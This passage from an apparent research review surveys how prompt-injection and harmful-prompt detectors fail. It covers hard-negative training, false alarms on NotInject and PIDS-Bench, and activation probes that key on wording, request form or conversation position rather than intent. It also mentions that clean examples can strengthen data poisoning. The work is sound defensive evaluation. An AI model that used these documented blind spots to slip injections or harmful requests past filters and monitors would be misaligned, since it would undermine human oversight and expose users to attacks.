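With 1,000 sentences, about 1% of the training data, false alarms on NotInject fell by 64% and the detector missed slightly fewer attacks. With 2,000, the false alarm rate fell another 5 points, but the rate of missed attacks rose 6 points. The detector may have begun to treat trigger words as a sign of safety, much as image-text models learned to reject any altered caption.

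Li and Liu reached 87% accuracy on NotInject by retraining the detector from scratch with the new sentences, but continuing to train the existing detector with them raised its accuracy only from 64% to 68%. The keyword weight in the two-feature model also stayed in place when training continued on a hard negative.

The gain on NotInject may overstate the improvement. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test and the added sentences from the same kind of prompt, so the detector could have learned to recognise their style. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that adding hard negatives to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on specially made prompts but left many on security-related prompts from public collections. Adding more hard negatives of the same kind didn't close this gap.

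One of Shire and Kim's detectors had an F1 score above 0.98 on an ordinary held-out test but flagged about a third of the public prompts. Even with adjusted thresholds, none of the three detectors they trained kept an F1 score of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of the public prompts. Prompts structured like attacks caused most of the false alarms, whatever their source. Shire and Kim did not try hard negatives resembling the public prompts, which might work better.

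Newer filters raise fewer false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that Prompt Guard 2 flagged far fewer harmless tool outputs (text that programs and websites return to an AI agent) than the first version did. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that a filter called LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms on NotInject. Another filter, Granite, had a false alarm rate of 1.8% with one trigger word and 10.6% with three. These two filters look for unsafe content in general, so a low rate on NotInject doesn't show that they can detect injections. Llama Guard 3 also had a low rate.

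### Wording and meaning in a model's activations

A filter can also use a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. Developers train a small classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful from harmless prompts based on their activations. Activations reflect the whole context, so a probe could in principle detect harmful meaning where a word-based filter can't.

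*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined whether probes react to words instead of intent. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets. But a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%, so one cannot tell from these datasets whether a probe had learned more than wording. The probes did much worse on new datasets. One probe for Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 29% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench.

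The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For a third version, GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless prompts. The table shows accuracy on AdvBench, where the right label is "harmful" for the original prompts and "harmless" for the other two versions.

| Model | Original prompts | Harmful content replaced | Replaced and rephrased |
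|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

A filter that reacted only to words such as "bomb" would have accepted the prompts in the middle column, which no longer contained those words. The probes flagged about three quarters of these prompts, so the probes were relying mainly on the form of the request. They also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words, although the form of those prompts may have contributed.

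The recovery after rephrasing is weaker evidence. The probes had labelled most harmful prompts from new datasets "harmless", so they may have given the rephrased prompts the same label only because those prompts were unfamiliar.

When the researchers asked the language models directly whether a prompt was safe, accuracy was between 96.5% and 100%. They conclude that the models can recognise harm but that probes fail to use this ability. However, the direct test used only ordinary prompts from four datasets and left out XSTest and the prompts with replaced content, so it doesn't show whether the models themselves would have judged the hard cases correctly.

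These probes had no hard negatives in training, so their errors don't prove that the activations lack the right information. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested what happens when the training data include them. Their probes had to flag when an AI agent had just received injected text. In the usual training data, these moments differ from harmless ones in their position in the conversation and the amount of text. A classifier given only position and amount of text ranked an attack above a harmless case 91% to 98% of the time.

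The researchers added two kinds of hard negative: the same moment in the same task without the attack, and a harmless notice formatted like an attack. The table shows the share of harmless cases that the probes flagged, as a median across six language models. The last column covers ordinary instructions to a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

| Training data | Same moment without the attack | Harmless notice formatted like an attack | Ordinary instruction to a person |
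|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With same-moment negatives | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With formatted notices | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Each kind of hard negative worked best against its own kind of false alarm, as we would expect if the probes had learned two separate shortcuts. The last column is the best evidence of a broader improvement, because none of the probes had trained on such instructions.

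The final version of the probe also trained on attacks without the usual formatting. In applications that appeared in training, it caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% for the same classifier trained on standard data. In new applications, false alarms remained low, but at the default threshold the probe caught 58% of one group of attacks, down from 89%. Kale and Vishwanath found that its scores were lower overall there, so a lower threshold might catch some of the attacks it missed.

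*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) points out that a probe can score each harmful request above its harmless partner and still score some harmless requests above harmful ones from other pairs. Lowering the threshold to catch more harmful requests can therefore block more harmless ones.

Contrasting examples can also sharpen an unwanted rule. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean ones can strengthen the effect of poisoned training data.

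Shortcuts may not fully explain why classifiers do worse on new datasets. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite earlier work by Fomin in which classifiers ranked harmful prompts much less reliably on datasets left out of training, and dataset-specific shortcuts did not explain the drop. In their own experiments, adding an instruction to classify the input before reading the model's activations improved the ranking on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points out of 100. For two of the three models, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain is not evidence that the probes had begun to detect harmful intent.
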